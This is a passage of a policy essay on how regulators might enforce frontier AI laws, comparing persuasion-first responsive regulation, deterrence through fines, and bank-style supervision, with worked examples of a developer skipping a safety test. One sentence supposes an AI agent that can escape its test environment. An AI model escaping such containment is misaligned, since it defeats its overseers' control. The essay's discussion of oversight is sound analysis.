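The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar conclusion in 1984 without assuming that companies have any sense of responsibility. He treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. In his example, which Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce, a factory emits sulphur. The table shows how much sulphur the regulator gets the company to remove in a year and the company's costs for that year.

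| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 100 tons removed, company pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, company pays $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons removed, company pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, company pays $3 million |

A cooperative regulator overlooks technical breaches, and a cooperative company uses that freedom to cut pollution in the cheapest way that works. A punitive regulator enforces the rules exactly as written, so it might make the company install the filter named in the regulations even though the company has already found a better method.

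In any single year, evasion saves the company $1 million whether or not the regulator punishes it, and punishment removes 25 more tons whether or not the company evades. If each side considers only that year, the company evades and the regulator punishes, so 75 tons are removed at a cost of $3 million. Both would prefer 100 tons removed at a cost of $2 million.

Repeated dealings can get them there. Scholz's regulator plays "tit-for-tat": it cooperates first, punishes in the year after the company evades, and cooperates again once the company complies. Adding up his figures over the first ten years of an open-ended relationship gives these totals:

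| Regulator's strategy | Company's behaviour | Company's cost | Sulphur removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punishes | Always evades | $10 million | 500 tons |
| Always punishes | Always evades | $30 million | 750 tons |
| Tit-for-tat | Always complies | $20 million | 1,000 tons |
| Tit-for-tat | Evades in the first year, then complies | $21 million | 975 tons |
| Tit-for-tat | Always evades | $28 million | 725 tons |

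Constant punishment does badly because it gives the company no reason to comply. Complying would cost the company $40 million and evading costs $30 million, so it evades. Under tit-for-tat, compliance is the company's cheapest option and also removes the most sulphur. Evading once saves $1 million that year but costs an extra $2 million the next, when the company complies and the regulator still punishes it. Evasion therefore isn't worthwhile for a company that values next year's money at more than half of this year's.

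Forgiveness gives a company that has already cheated a reason to stop. If the regulator never forgave, the company would pay $3 million a year indefinitely and might as well keep evading. With forgiveness, it can pay $4 million for one year and then go back to paying $2 million a year.

The regulator also has to resist the temptation to turn on a cooperating company. Doing so could gain it 25 tons in the short run, but the company would stop cooperating the following year. An AI regulator would face this temptation whenever a developer voluntarily reported an incident. The report might be all the evidence it needs for a fine, but a developer that was fined might stop reporting incidents.

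### Whether frontier developers fit the game

Scholz's figures are only an illustration, but they help show that his strategy depends on repeated dealings, breaches the regulator can detect, a credible top sanction and reversible harm.

A regulator will deal with each frontier developer many times, which puts it in a much better position than a customs officer facing a foreign trader who will never return. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that persuasion fails in that case if the company is out for profit. But the stakes for a developer may differ greatly between releases, whereas evasion in Scholz's game saves the same $1 million every year. If skipping a test let a developer launch before its main rival, and the early launch was worth $50 million, an extra cost of $2 million next year would not stop it. A developer that expected its next model to decide the race would care even less about its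 future relations with a regulator.

Detection is a bigger problem, because tit-for-tat assumes that the regulator knows what the company did last year. On Scholz's figures, a company gains from a single evasion whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. A regulator could easily detect missing documents more than half the time, but it would probably detect falsified test results less often than that unless an employee reported them. The regulator may also mistake an honest error for evasion and punish it, and the company may then think the regulator was the one that stopped cooperating.

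Whether the top sanction is credible depends on where the developer is. California's penalties are too small to deter a large developer. The EU's are much larger but may still fall short. Braithwaite's OECD paper describes a "deterrence trap": if a type of offence earns $10 million on average and the regulator can prove only one case in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to deter a company that weighs the expected gain against the expected fine. Suppose a developer gained €100 million by concealing a missed test and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed €1 billion, but the EU maximum for a developer with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million.

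Braithwaite recommends that regulators stop relying on fines at that point and take away the company's ability to do harm. The Commission can do this by withdrawing a model from the market. But a developer might reasonably doubt that the Commission would go that far, because thousands of businesses may depend on a popular model and withdrawing it would probably anger the US government. A narrower restriction could be more believable, such as keeping the model available but preventing it from acting on the internet without human approval.

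Some breaches do harm that cannot be undone. A developer that publishes its documentation a month late can usually fix that. But one that lets people download a dangerous model cannot get the copies back, and forgiving the company later does not help anyone the model has helped to injure. In Scholz's example, the regulator can accept losing the first round because 50 tons of sulphur is tolerable harm in exchange for learning that the company cheats. For some AI breaches, the harm done in the first round may be too serious to accept.

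### Objections and replies

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that the pyramid gives too much weight to whether a company cooperates. They want regulators to respond also to the company's culture and ways of thinking, the institutions around the regulator, how different tools interact, how well the whole system is performing, and changes in any of these. For example, a developer with no hostility towards the regulator might skip a test because a rival has just announced a launch date, and a warning letter would do little to reduce that competitive pressure.

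Their point about institutions is a particular problem for AI. Scholz's game has one regulator, but OpenAI faces several, including the European Commission, California's attorney general and the FTC. If it informally admitted a mistake to the Commission, it might later have to explain the same mistake to a judge in California. The AI Office can promise only its own leniency, and a developer's lawyers will consider that before letting anyone talk.

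Supporters of responsive regulation can reply that Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that the best strategy depends on context, regulatory culture and history, and that the steps in their pyramid were only an example. Braithwaite has also accepted that regulators should look for other ways to solve a problem at the same level, such as bringing in new partners, before they move up. These replies are fair, and a regulator that weighs half a dozen factors may make better decisions, but companies will find its next move harder to predict. Scholz thought tit-for-tat worked partly because it was simple enough for the other side to recognise.

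Another objection is that escalation is too slow for catastrophic risks. Gunningham and Sinclair, who broadly support the pyramid, describe an example in their chapter of Drahos's collection. After a near meltdown at an American nuclear plant, the industry set up its own safety body, which tried to improve poorly performing plants through education, peer pressure and increasingly threatening letters. When some plants still did not improve, the safety body turned to the government regulator, which had the power to close a plant. Escalating that far took five years, and a frontier developer would replace its leading model many times in that period.

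Gunningham and Sinclair say that gradual escalation is wrong where there is a serious risk of imminent and irreversible loss or of catastrophic damage. Braithwaite agrees that a regulator may sometimes start with tougher measures. He presumes that regulators should talk first, even in cases of very serious wrongdoing, unless there are compelling reasons not to. For example, the police need not negotiate with a man who has killed one hostage and is threatening to kill another.

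This reply works in principle, but somebody has to decide which AI risks are compelling enough. If a small chance of catastrophe is sufficient, the exception could cover almost every frontier model and leave little of the presumption. But a regulator that has to wait for clear evidence of danger may act too late. The regulator would probably do better to separate protection from punishment. It could restrict a model at once because the risk is high, and still start with persuasion with the people responsible for the breach.

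Persuasion can also turn into capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The mines inspectors who announced their visits had come close to this. Braithwaite describes another case, in which an Australian regulator negotiated with the tobacco industry over an advertisement claiming that nobody had proved passive smoking dangerous. The agency's head, a former director of the country's largest tobacco company, agreed to a corrected advertisement that also broke the law. A court ruled it illegal only after a consumer federation risked bankruptcy to bring an appeal.

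To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite would give outside groups, such as trade unions or consumer organisations, the same information as the regulator and the same right to take a company to court. Most AI laws do not go that far. A watchdog such as the Midas Project can publicise a complaint, but it cannot seek penalties under California's law.

### Persuasion and the missed test

When a regulator first learns of the missed test, it doesn't know whether the company overlooked it, a manager decided to skip it, or missing it was part of a deception. Supporters of responsive regulation would normally have the regulator start by asking the company why it missed the test. Since a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could do irreversible harm, the regulator could also ask the company to restrict the model until the test is done, and order the restriction if the company refuses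 and the law allows it.

If the developer forgot the test, the case looks like what the FAA treats as a simple mistake. The company would run the test, add it to the release checklist and make a named person responsible for it. The regulator would not impose a fine unless the results showed an unacceptable risk. It should still keep a written record, without finding a breach, because a second forgotten test would be much harder to excuse.

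The manager who skipped the test to save two weeks is a harder case, and the FAA's programme and the pyramid can lead to different outcomes. The FAA would rule out correction alone because the breach was intentional. Under the pyramid, the regulator would give more weight to what the company did when asked, and might stop at a warning if it admitted everything and changed its procedures. That would encourage other companies to be honest, but it would also let a developer skip the test, earn two weeks of extra revenue and then apologise. A sensible compromise might be to make the company give up at least what it gained from the early launch, and to reserve further penalties for a repeat breach.

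A company that altered its documentation and lied to the regulator has already refused the chance to cooperate, so the regulator should go straight to a civil penalty or, where the lie is a crime, to prosecution. But the regulator first has to discover the lie, and a slow, friendly opening gives the company time to improve its story. The first letter can be polite and still ask for the original test logs. The company can easily repeat a false published claim in its reply, but inventing the logs would take more work and probably involve more people, any of whom might report it.

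## The case for early and heavy penalties

Supporters of deterrence want regulators to make breaches unprofitable from the start, while companies are still working out what they can get away with. A friendly first letter does not do this, because it costs the developer nothing.

### How large a fine has to be

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. In his model, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses. The assumption may fit companies better than burglars, because companies employ people to estimate gains and losses before a decision.

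Suppose a breach earns a company a gain *G*, and the company then has a chance *p* of paying a fine *F*. On average, the breach leaves it with *G* − *pF*. Complying leaves it with nothing extra, so the breach is worthwhile if *G* is larger than *pF*. Compliance becomes the better choice when:

*F* > *G* / *p*

*No Soul to Damn*, by the law professor John Coffee (1981), gives the example of an offence that earns $1 million and has a 25% chance of being detected. The fine has to reach $4 million just to cancel the gain.

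The chance *p* depends on every step between the breach and the fine. If a regulator discovers half of all breaches and wins half of the resulting cases, *p* is one quarter. A rule that requires proof of intent makes cases harder to win, as Coffee points out, so it raises the fine needed to deter a breach.

Becker recommended the policy with the lowest total cost, counting investigations, courts and punishment as well as the harm from offences, even if some offences still occurred. A fine mostly moves money from one party to another, while investigations use up staff. A one-in-ten chance of a €1 billion fine has the same expected cost to a company as an even chance of a €200 million fine, but requires fewer officials. Larger, rarer fines would therefore suit the AI Office, which has few staff.

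But the two threats are equal only for a company that is indifferent to risk. Becker showed that offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a larger punishment. Coffee cites role-playing experiments in which businesspeople made riskier decisions in small groups than alone, perhaps because groups are more optimistic. If the people who approve a model launch behave the same way, large but unlikely fines will deter them less than the formula suggests. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) also concludes that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, and that governments may get more from spending on detection than from raising the maximum penalty.

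### The sums for an early release

In the missed-test example, running the test would have delayed the launch by two weeks. To estimate the gain from skipping it, assume the following, none of which comes from a real company:

- The developer had a turnover of €20 billion in its last financial year, and sales have stayed at that level.
- The new model adds a fifth to sales from the day it launches.
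- Half of the extra sales is profit.
- Skipping the test has no other effect on sales or costs.

The extra sales come to about €154 million over two weeks, so the gain is about €77 million. Dividing by the chance of a fine gives the minimum that would deter the company:

| Chance of a fine | Minimum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | €77 million | 0.4% |
| 1 in 2 | €154 million | 0.8% |
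| 1 in 4 | €308 million | 1.5% |
| 1 in 8 | €615 million | 3.1% |
| 1 in 20 | €1.54 billion | 7.7% |

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €600 million here, is enough to deter the company if it thinks it has more than about a 13% chance of paying it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small. If a dollar is worth about a euro, even a developer certain to pay for one violation would earn the money back in a little over four hours of early sales.

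The EU maximum looks weaker under other assumptions. If the test would have delayed the launch by three months, the gain from skipping it would be €500 million, and the maximum fine would deter the company only if it put the chance of being fined above 83%. The Commission may also impose less than the maximum. With a typical fine of €200 million, offsetting even the two-week gain would require about a 38% chance of a fine. However, the formula leaves out the customers a company can lose in a scandal before any fine arrives.

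The EU cap is based on turnover in the previous financial year, while news reports about AI companies often give an unaudited "run rate", usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company whose monthly revenue rose steadily from €1 billion to €3 billion over a year would report a run rate of €36 billion, but its turnover for the year would be about €24 billion. At 3% of turnover, the cap would be about €720 million, not the €1.08 billion implied by the run rate.

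Fast growth makes the capped fine a weaker deterrent, because the gain depends on this year's sales and the cap on last year's. If the developer in the example had doubled its sales since the end of its financial year, it would gain €154 million from the early launch, while the maximum fine would still be €600 million. The chance of a fine would have to be about 26%, instead of 13%, for the expected fine to equal the gain.

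A regulator could instead base the fine on the harm. *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman, 1981) describes the standard economic argument that the expected punishment should equal the damage, whoever the offender is. People would then commit only offences whose benefit to them exceeds the harm to others. If a developer skipped a test of whether its model can help build a biological weapon, the possible damage could be many times the developer's gain, so the fine would be much higher. But nobody can reliably estimate that damage, whereas a regulator could estimate the gain from the developer's sales forecasts.

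### Why supporters want penalties soon

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Henna Virkkunen. They asked the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", as Soares reported, and argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet said that SaferAI and the other signatories wanted this on record before the first decisions, so that nobody could dismiss it as criticism after the fact.

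Touzet also argued that the Commission should not wait for a major incident. She suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, but warned against ignoring biological risks or loss of control just because neither had yet produced a visible "warning shot". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), some public bodies, including the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules.

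Becker's formula helps explain why Touzet thinks the first months could set the tone for years. Deterrence depends on a company's own estimate of *p*, and under a new law the company has no past cases to base an estimate on. The first few decisions will therefore strongly influence that estimate. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly argue that a well-publicized case may do more by convincing other companies that they could be next than by punishing the defendant.

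An early case can also backfire. If the Commission fined a developer over an unclear duty and then lost in court, other developers would lower their estimates of *p*. A first case about a missing document would be safer than one about a disputed risk assessment, although the fine would probably be smaller.

The criminologists Frank Pearce, Steve Tombs and David Whyte object to leniency for a different reason. They argue that regulators who respond to corporate breaches mainly with advice treat corporate offending as less serious than crime, even where it injures or kills people. On this view, starting with persuasion would be unfair even if it improved compliance, because a burglar who promised to do better would still face a charge.

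The comparison with burglary is convincing only for some breaches. Many regulatory offences are wrong only because a law forbids them, and a developer that misreads a vague new duty has done nothing like breaking into a house. A manager who knowingly skips a test for biological weapons risks to launch sooner is much closer to an ordinary criminal, since he is putting strangers at risk for money.

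### When the necessary fine is too large

Coffee invented the term "deterrence trap", which Braithwaite later used in his OECD paper, for cases where the fine needed to deter a company is more than the company can pay. If a company worth $10 million can earn $1 million from an offence and has an 8% chance of being punished, the fine must be $12.5 million to deter it, which no court could collect. Nor can a court send the company to prison, as it could a person who cannot pay.

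A large frontier developer could probably raise €1.5 billion from investors if it had to, so the legal maximum would limit its fine to well below what it could pay. Legislators could fix that by raising the maximum. A smaller developer that spends more than it earns might be unable to pay a fine large enough to deter it, which is the trap Coffee described.

Large fines also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Shareholders lose first, then lenders. If the fine is large enough, the company may lay off staff, and where competition is weak it may raise its prices. An AI developer might be tempted to cut its safety team first, because that team brings in no revenue. It would find it harder to raise prices, because customers could switch to a rival's model.

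Fines have often been low, partly because judges know who ends up paying them. The US electrical equipment makers that conspired to fix prices in the 1950s paid an average of $16,550 each, and General Electric's fine was 0.1% of its profit.

Penalties have grown since then, but so have the gains from breaking the rules. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee, 2022) gives the example of Standard Chartered, which allegedly gained about $7 billion by breaking US sanctions on Iran and paid $674 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine would have had to be $28 billion to deter the violation, which Coffee thinks would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank.

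Coffee does not accept that shareholders are simply innocent victims. A few investment funds now hold enough shares in most large American companies to replace the directors, but they rarely do, because a fine on one company barely affects a fund that owns shares in thousands. He thinks higher penalties might change that. The argument may be stronger for a frontier developer with a few large backers, who have more to lose from a single fine and can speak directly to the chief executive.

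### Small fines as a price

A fine can also make behaviour worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks the researchers only counted how many parents collected their children late. Then six centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child (under $3, compared with a monthly fee of about $380) for arriving at least ten minutes late. After twelve weeks the centres dropped the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

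Averaging the results for each group gives the number of late collections per centre per week:

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. The contract had not specified what would happen to a parent who was often late, so parents worried that the centre might do something serious, such as exclude their child. Once the centre announced a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst it would do, and they still believed this after the centre dropped the fine.

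An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Before the first European fine, a developer that skips a test has to consider that it might lose access to the EU market. If the Commission's first response to a serious breach were a €5 million fine, every developer might treat that as the price of a breach. The experiment therefore gives some support to imposing no penalty until the regulator is ready to impose a substantial one.

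The daycare study is a weaker argument against heavy fines than against small ones. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped parents from coming late. The parents may also have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until they could pay for it, whereas a company that already treats safety rules as a cost has less guilt for a fine to remove. At least for a company with billions in revenue, California's maximum fine looks more like the study's 10-shekel fine than the EU's does.

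### Whether penalties discourage companies from reporting incidents

A more serious worry is that companies will hide their mistakes. Some economists argue that harsh corporate penalties reduce internal monitoring, because a company that finds and reports an offence is then penalised for it. The managers in New South Wales who stopped talking to mine inspectors behaved much as these economists would expect.

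Coffee replies that companies rarely report themselves, despite legal incentives to do so. He cites a study of several multinational companies' internal records, which found at least two instances of misconduct per company per week, far more than public enforcement data suggests. If companies already report so little, heavier penalties would not reduce reporting by much. But frontier developers may differ. Some have disclosed serious incidents, and heavy penalties could discourage them from disclosing more.

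Coffee's solution is to reduce a company's penalty only if it reports the offence itself and identifies everyone who was involved or knew about it. The company would get no credit just for having had a compliance programme, since the programme had evidently failed.

The reduced penalty for self-reporting has to be lower than the expected cost of staying silent but higher than the gain from the breach. In the early-release example, suppose a developer that stays silent has a one-in-four chance of paying the €600 million maximum, an average cost of €150 million. A reduced penalty of €100 million would make reporting cheaper than silence and still exceed the €77 million gain. If the chance of a fine were one in eight, silence would cost €75 million on average, which is less than the gain, so no reduced penalty could both attract reports and make the breach unprofitable.

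Heavy penalties can therefore encourage companies to report their own breaches, provided that detection is reasonably likely and the discount for reporting is reliable. But this incentive applies to companies that know they have committed a breach. It does little for an engineer who has noticed something odd in a test log and is deciding whether to write it down. A clear promise not to punish honest mistakes may matter more to that engineer than the size of the company's discount.

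### Penalties that do not rely on large fines

Regulators could instead punish the people who made the decision. A 40% chance of detection may deter a company, but a manager who has a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a profit target may commit the offence anyway. A fine on the company affects him only indirectly. Coffee would prosecute the company and the manager together, because each then has a reason to give evidence against the other.

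Senior executives are harder to convict because they can set demanding targets and avoid asking how their staff meet them. Executives at frontier developers may be easier to convict than most, because they probably approve major launches themselves. But the AI laws would need to change first, since the EU's fines for model breaches and California's civil penalties apply to the developer, not to its managers.

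Coffee would get around the problem by penalising senior managers as a group. When a court convicts a company, it would limit the shares and stock options that the company could give its top executives for a period. Nobody would have to prove which of them knew about the offence. Managers would lose money if a colleague broke the law, so they would have a reason to watch each other. The limit would also remove an incentive to take legal risks. Valeant, a drug company, offered its chief executive no performance shares unless the total return to shareholders reached 15% over three years, and more than 1.2 million if it reached 45%. The company raised the prices of some drugs by 600% or more.

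Critics say that good executives would leave for companies that could still pay them in shares. Coffee thinks few would, because much of an executive's value comes from knowing a particular company. This reasoning applies less well to AI, where rival developers do similar work and compete for the same people.

Coffee has also proposed an "equity fine", which the company pays in new shares instead of cash. Suppose investors value a developer with €20 billion in turnover at €400 billion. Shares amounting to 1% of the company would be worth €4 billion, over six times the EU's maximum fine, and the company would not have to cut jobs to pay. The existing shareholders would bear the cost, which Coffee (2021) considers part of the purpose, since a penalty deters only if someone feels it. At an AI developer, those shareholders may include researchers who had nothing to do with the breach. No current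 AI law provides for such a fine.

A court can also make a company surrender its profits from the breach, as California wants in its case against OpenAI. Surrendering profits alone cannot deter a company that expects to avoid punishment most of the time. With a one-in-eight chance of losing a €77 million gain, the developer would on average keep about €67 million. But surrendering the gain reduces the additional fine needed to deter the company by the same amount. With a one-in-eight chance of punishment, the minimum fine falls from €615 million to €538 million, which is within the EU maximum.

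Finally, a regulator can limit the company's business, as the US Federal Reserve did when it capped the growth of the bank Wells Fargo. In the early-release example, suspending the new model for 16 weeks would cost the developer about €615 million in profit, and no statutory cap applies to that loss. But customers would suffer too. The Commission would also have to justify the suspension as a way to reduce a risk or secure compliance, so it could not choose 16 weeks just because the cost matched the fine it wanted.

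### A fine for the missed test

Supporters of heavy penalties would probably fine the developer even if it had forgotten the test. Suppose a reliable release checklist costs €1 million a year to run, and a developer without one has a one-in-twenty chance each year of missing a test and paying a fine. Any fine above €20 million would then cost the developer more on average than the checklist. EU law allows such a fine because it covers negligent breaches, but California's $1 million penalty would be too small. A strict regulator might also want to take the €77 million that the company earned by accident.

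An apology and a new procedure would not be enough in the case of the manager who skipped the test to save two weeks. The company should lose the whole gain and pay a fine large enough to make up for the times it would not have been caught. If the chance of a fine is one in four, the company should give up the €77 million gain and pay a fine of at least €231 million. The manager should lose his bonus, and perhaps his job, because otherwise he may well do it again before the next launch.

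Concealment requires the largest penalty because it makes detection less likely. If only one concealed breach in twenty ends in a fine, the fine must be at least €1.54 billion to deter concealment. Two maximum EU fines, one for the missed test and one for the false answer to the regulator, would total only €1.2 billion, so the Commission would also have to restrict the model. Prosecutors could charge the people who lied if a criminal law covered the false answer. Improving the odds of detection might be cheaper. If whistleblower protection raised the chance of a fine to one in four, a fine of €308 million would be enough, about half of what the Commission can already impose for a single breach.

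## The case for continuous supervision

A heavy fine deters little if the regulator rarely detects breaches. Supporters of supervision would put most of the effort into detecting them, by having officials watch a few companies continuously. Regulators have supervised large banks this way for decades, and Wills wants something similar for frontier developers.

### When supervision is justified

Wills recommends supervision only for some industries, because it gives officials a lot of power and sometimes little accountability. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, supervision could achieve it, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets all three. The first is probably the hardest to establish, since the European and Californian laws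 are too new to have clearly failed.

Wills opposes relying on rules alone mainly because AI changes so fast that they soon go out of date. Rules can also apply too late. A rule requiring safety tests before public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, which happened during testing. The supervisors he proposes would also examine unreleased models and how developers use AI in their own work.

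Rules can be too strict as well. Many of the worst risks are still speculative, so a detailed rule written now might forbid something harmless. Supervisors could gather information, then intervene if a risk turned out to be real. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, then adding specific rules over time. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. They accept that more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong.

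Wills would give supervisors considerably more access than the AI Office has when it investigates a model:

| Power | Wills's supervisors | AI Office, for models |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain internal documents | Yes | Yes |
| Interview employees | Yes, at all levels | No |
| Observe internal meetings | Yes | No |
| Require changes to a model | Yes | Yes, usually after an evaluation |
| Delay a release | Yes | In urgent cases |
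| Revoke a licence | In extreme cases | No licence exists |

He expects supervisors to start mainly by spreading good safety practices from one developer to the others. They would delay releases or demand changes only if they found serious risks.

### Banks and nuclear plants

Supervision is most intensive in banking and nuclear power. Regulators in these industries receive information continuously, through regular reports, meetings and unscheduled questions. They also dedicate the same officials to one company for long enough to learn how it works and whom to ask.

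The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors at nuclear plants because much of what can go wrong there is physical. Bank supervisors mostly need documents, data and conversations, so they can do much of their work remotely. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main US bank regulators, stations staff at the largest banks, while British regulators generally don't. Supervising AI developers is probably closer to supervising banks. The main exception is work on a model's weights, which officials should examine at the developer's offices so that there is no second copy to steal.

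This much attention is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents can do great damage and there are few companies to supervise. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American banks. At that rate, supervising five to ten frontier developers would take 75 to 200 people.

Nuclear engineers and bankers also have agreed measures of risk, such as the probability of damage to a reactor core or the capital a bank holds against losses, but AI developers have nothing comparable. Supporters of supervision reasonably see this as a reason to trust flexible officials over fixed rules, but the lack of agreed measures also makes an official's judgement harder to defend when the company disagrees.

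### How a bank supervisor works

The Federal Reserve described its methods in a 2023 review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. For a bank with assets of $100 billion or more, the process is roughly this:

1. The regional Reserve Bank assigns a standing team to the bank, and the team plans its examinations around the bank's main risks.
2. Between examinations, the team meets managers and reads internal risk reports. It also examines several banks on the same subject, such as cybersecurity, to compare them.
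3. When the team finds a weakness, it sends the managers and the board a confidential finding called a "Matter Requiring Attention". For urgent problems it sends a "Matter Requiring Immediate Attention". The bank must correct both kinds, as Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* explains.
4. Each year the Federal Reserve rates the bank's capital, its ability to meet withdrawals and its governance. If it rates any of these "Deficient-1", it presumes that it should also seek a memorandum of understanding, an agreement in which the bank promises specific improvements.
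5. If private measures fail or the problem is serious enough, the Federal Reserve can issue a formal order, which it normally publishes.
6. The order can limit the bank's business until the bank fixes the problem.

The steps resemble the enforcement pyramid, but outsiders see only the last two. Banks take the private findings seriously because the officials who send them will also rate the bank, decide how closely to examine it next year and influence whether it can expand. Between a warning and a fine, a supervisor can therefore repeat the finding, take it to the board, lower the bank's rating or ask for an agreement, all without going to court.

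A private warning makes it easier for managers to admit a problem, since neither rivals nor people suing the company will read about it. But private warnings don't provide general deterrence. If a supervisor privately warned one AI developer about skipped tests, the others would learn nothing unless the supervisor raised the same issue with them.

### Silicon Valley Bank: warnings without enough pressure

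Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had 31 open findings, triple the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). Twelve were classed as urgent, including one that had been open since June 2020.

The supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses but were slow to act on them:

| Date | What happened |
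|---|---|
| February 2021 | The bank moved into the stricter programme for banks above $100 billion |
| July 2021 | A new team was due to take over |
| November 2021 | The team sent six findings about how the bank planned for withdrawals |
| May 2022 | It sent urgent findings about the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | The Federal Reserve rated the bank's governance deficient |
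| March 2023 | The bank failed, with the memorandum of understanding still in draft |

The team had considered the deficient rating in autumn 2021. The team and more senior officials decided they did not yet have enough support for that rating, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier.

Staff told the reviewers that, in the years before the failure, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. No formal policy required either. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an agreement about its information technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

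Michael Barr, who led the review, was partly criticising his predecessor's policies. But the law firm Davis Polk points out that the Federal Reserve's inspector general was harder on the supervisory staff and did not blame a less assertive culture. Whichever explanation is right, the supervisors had far more information about the bank than the AI Office is likely to get about a developer, and the bank still did not fix its problems in time.

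The long list of findings may have been a distraction. At least a dozen concerned information technology or data security. Only one was directly about how the bank modelled the risk from changing interest rates, and the team sent it less than four months before the failure. By then, higher rates had caused large losses on the bank's investments. An AI supervisor could similarly send a developer 20 findings about paperwork and one about an agent that can escape its test environment, and the developer might start with the paperwork because it is easier.

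### Wells Fargo: a limit on growth

The Federal Reserve was much tougher on Wells Fargo. In 2016 the public learned that the bank had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and more scandals followed. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve stopped the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management, as Schroeder and Anand (2025) reported in *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*.

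Wells Fargo executives expected to finish the work that year. The Federal Reserve rejected the bank's plans several times, and the chief executive stepped down in early 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). The Federal Reserve lifted the asset cap on 3 June 2025, after an outside review and its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the 2018 order in March 2026.

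The cap's cost has to be estimated from the profits the bank missed, because the cap was not a fine. Levitt, in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, put these at about $36 billion over the first seven years, assuming the bank would otherwise have grown in line with its main rivals. Bloomberg's figure when the cap ended was about $39 billion. For comparison, House Financial Services Committee Democrats cite a $35 million fine that Wells Fargo paid over its treatment of investment clients and a $385 million settlement over insurance. On Levitt's estimate, the cap cost about a thousand times as much as the $35 million fine.

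These estimates depend heavily on how fast Wells Fargo would have grown without the cap. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* found that other large US banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% while the cap was in force. Wells Fargo might have grown slowly anyway, given its reputation. But even in August 2020, when the estimate was only about $4 billion, Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Is Now One of the Costliest Bank Penalties* (2020) ranked the cap among the most expensive penalties a single regulator had ever imposed.

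A cap like this avoids some of the difficulties of setting a fine. The regulator does not have to estimate how much the company gained or how likely it was to be caught, because the cost keeps rising until the company fixes the problem. Other banks also noticed the cap. In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether the bank was under a secret cap. She gave a vague answer, and Citigroup's shares had fallen 5% by the time she clarified that it was not.

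The cap also hurt customers. When the US government offered emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic, Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million in loans by the time the program's first $349 billion ran out, even though the Federal Reserve had loosened the cap to help. The bank and the regulator also took months to agree on what the order meant by "adopt and implement" a remedy.

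For a frontier developer, the equivalent might be a limit on the computing power it can use to train new models until its safety controls pass an outside review. Existing customers could keep using the current model, so this threat would be more believable than one to withdraw it. But seven years under such a limit would almost certainly ruin the developer, and even six months could leave it well behind its rivals. The regulator would need to write down in advance what the developer had to do, and be ready to check the work quickly.

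### Capture, secrecy, staff and arbitrary power

Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to see its problems as its managers do. Some will also hope to work there. Wills thinks this risk is greatest where companies pay much more than the government, as AI developers do. Agencies in close contact with the companies they regulate also tend to prosecute less.

The usual remedies are to move supervisors to a different company every few years, make them wait before taking a job in the industry, and have other officials review their decisions. These would help, but with so few developers, a long waiting period could exclude a supervisor from most of the jobs she is qualified for. Many good candidates would then refuse to become supervisors.

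Keeping findings secret protects a weak supervisor as well as the company. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not see the 31 findings, so they could not ask why nobody had resolved them. Banks have a good argument for secrecy, because bad news can start a run. An AI developer's customers can't cause an overnight collapse in the same way, so an AI supervisor could probably publish the number and age of each developer's open findings. It would still have to keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details private, and Wills warns that holding such information makes supervisors a target for hackers.

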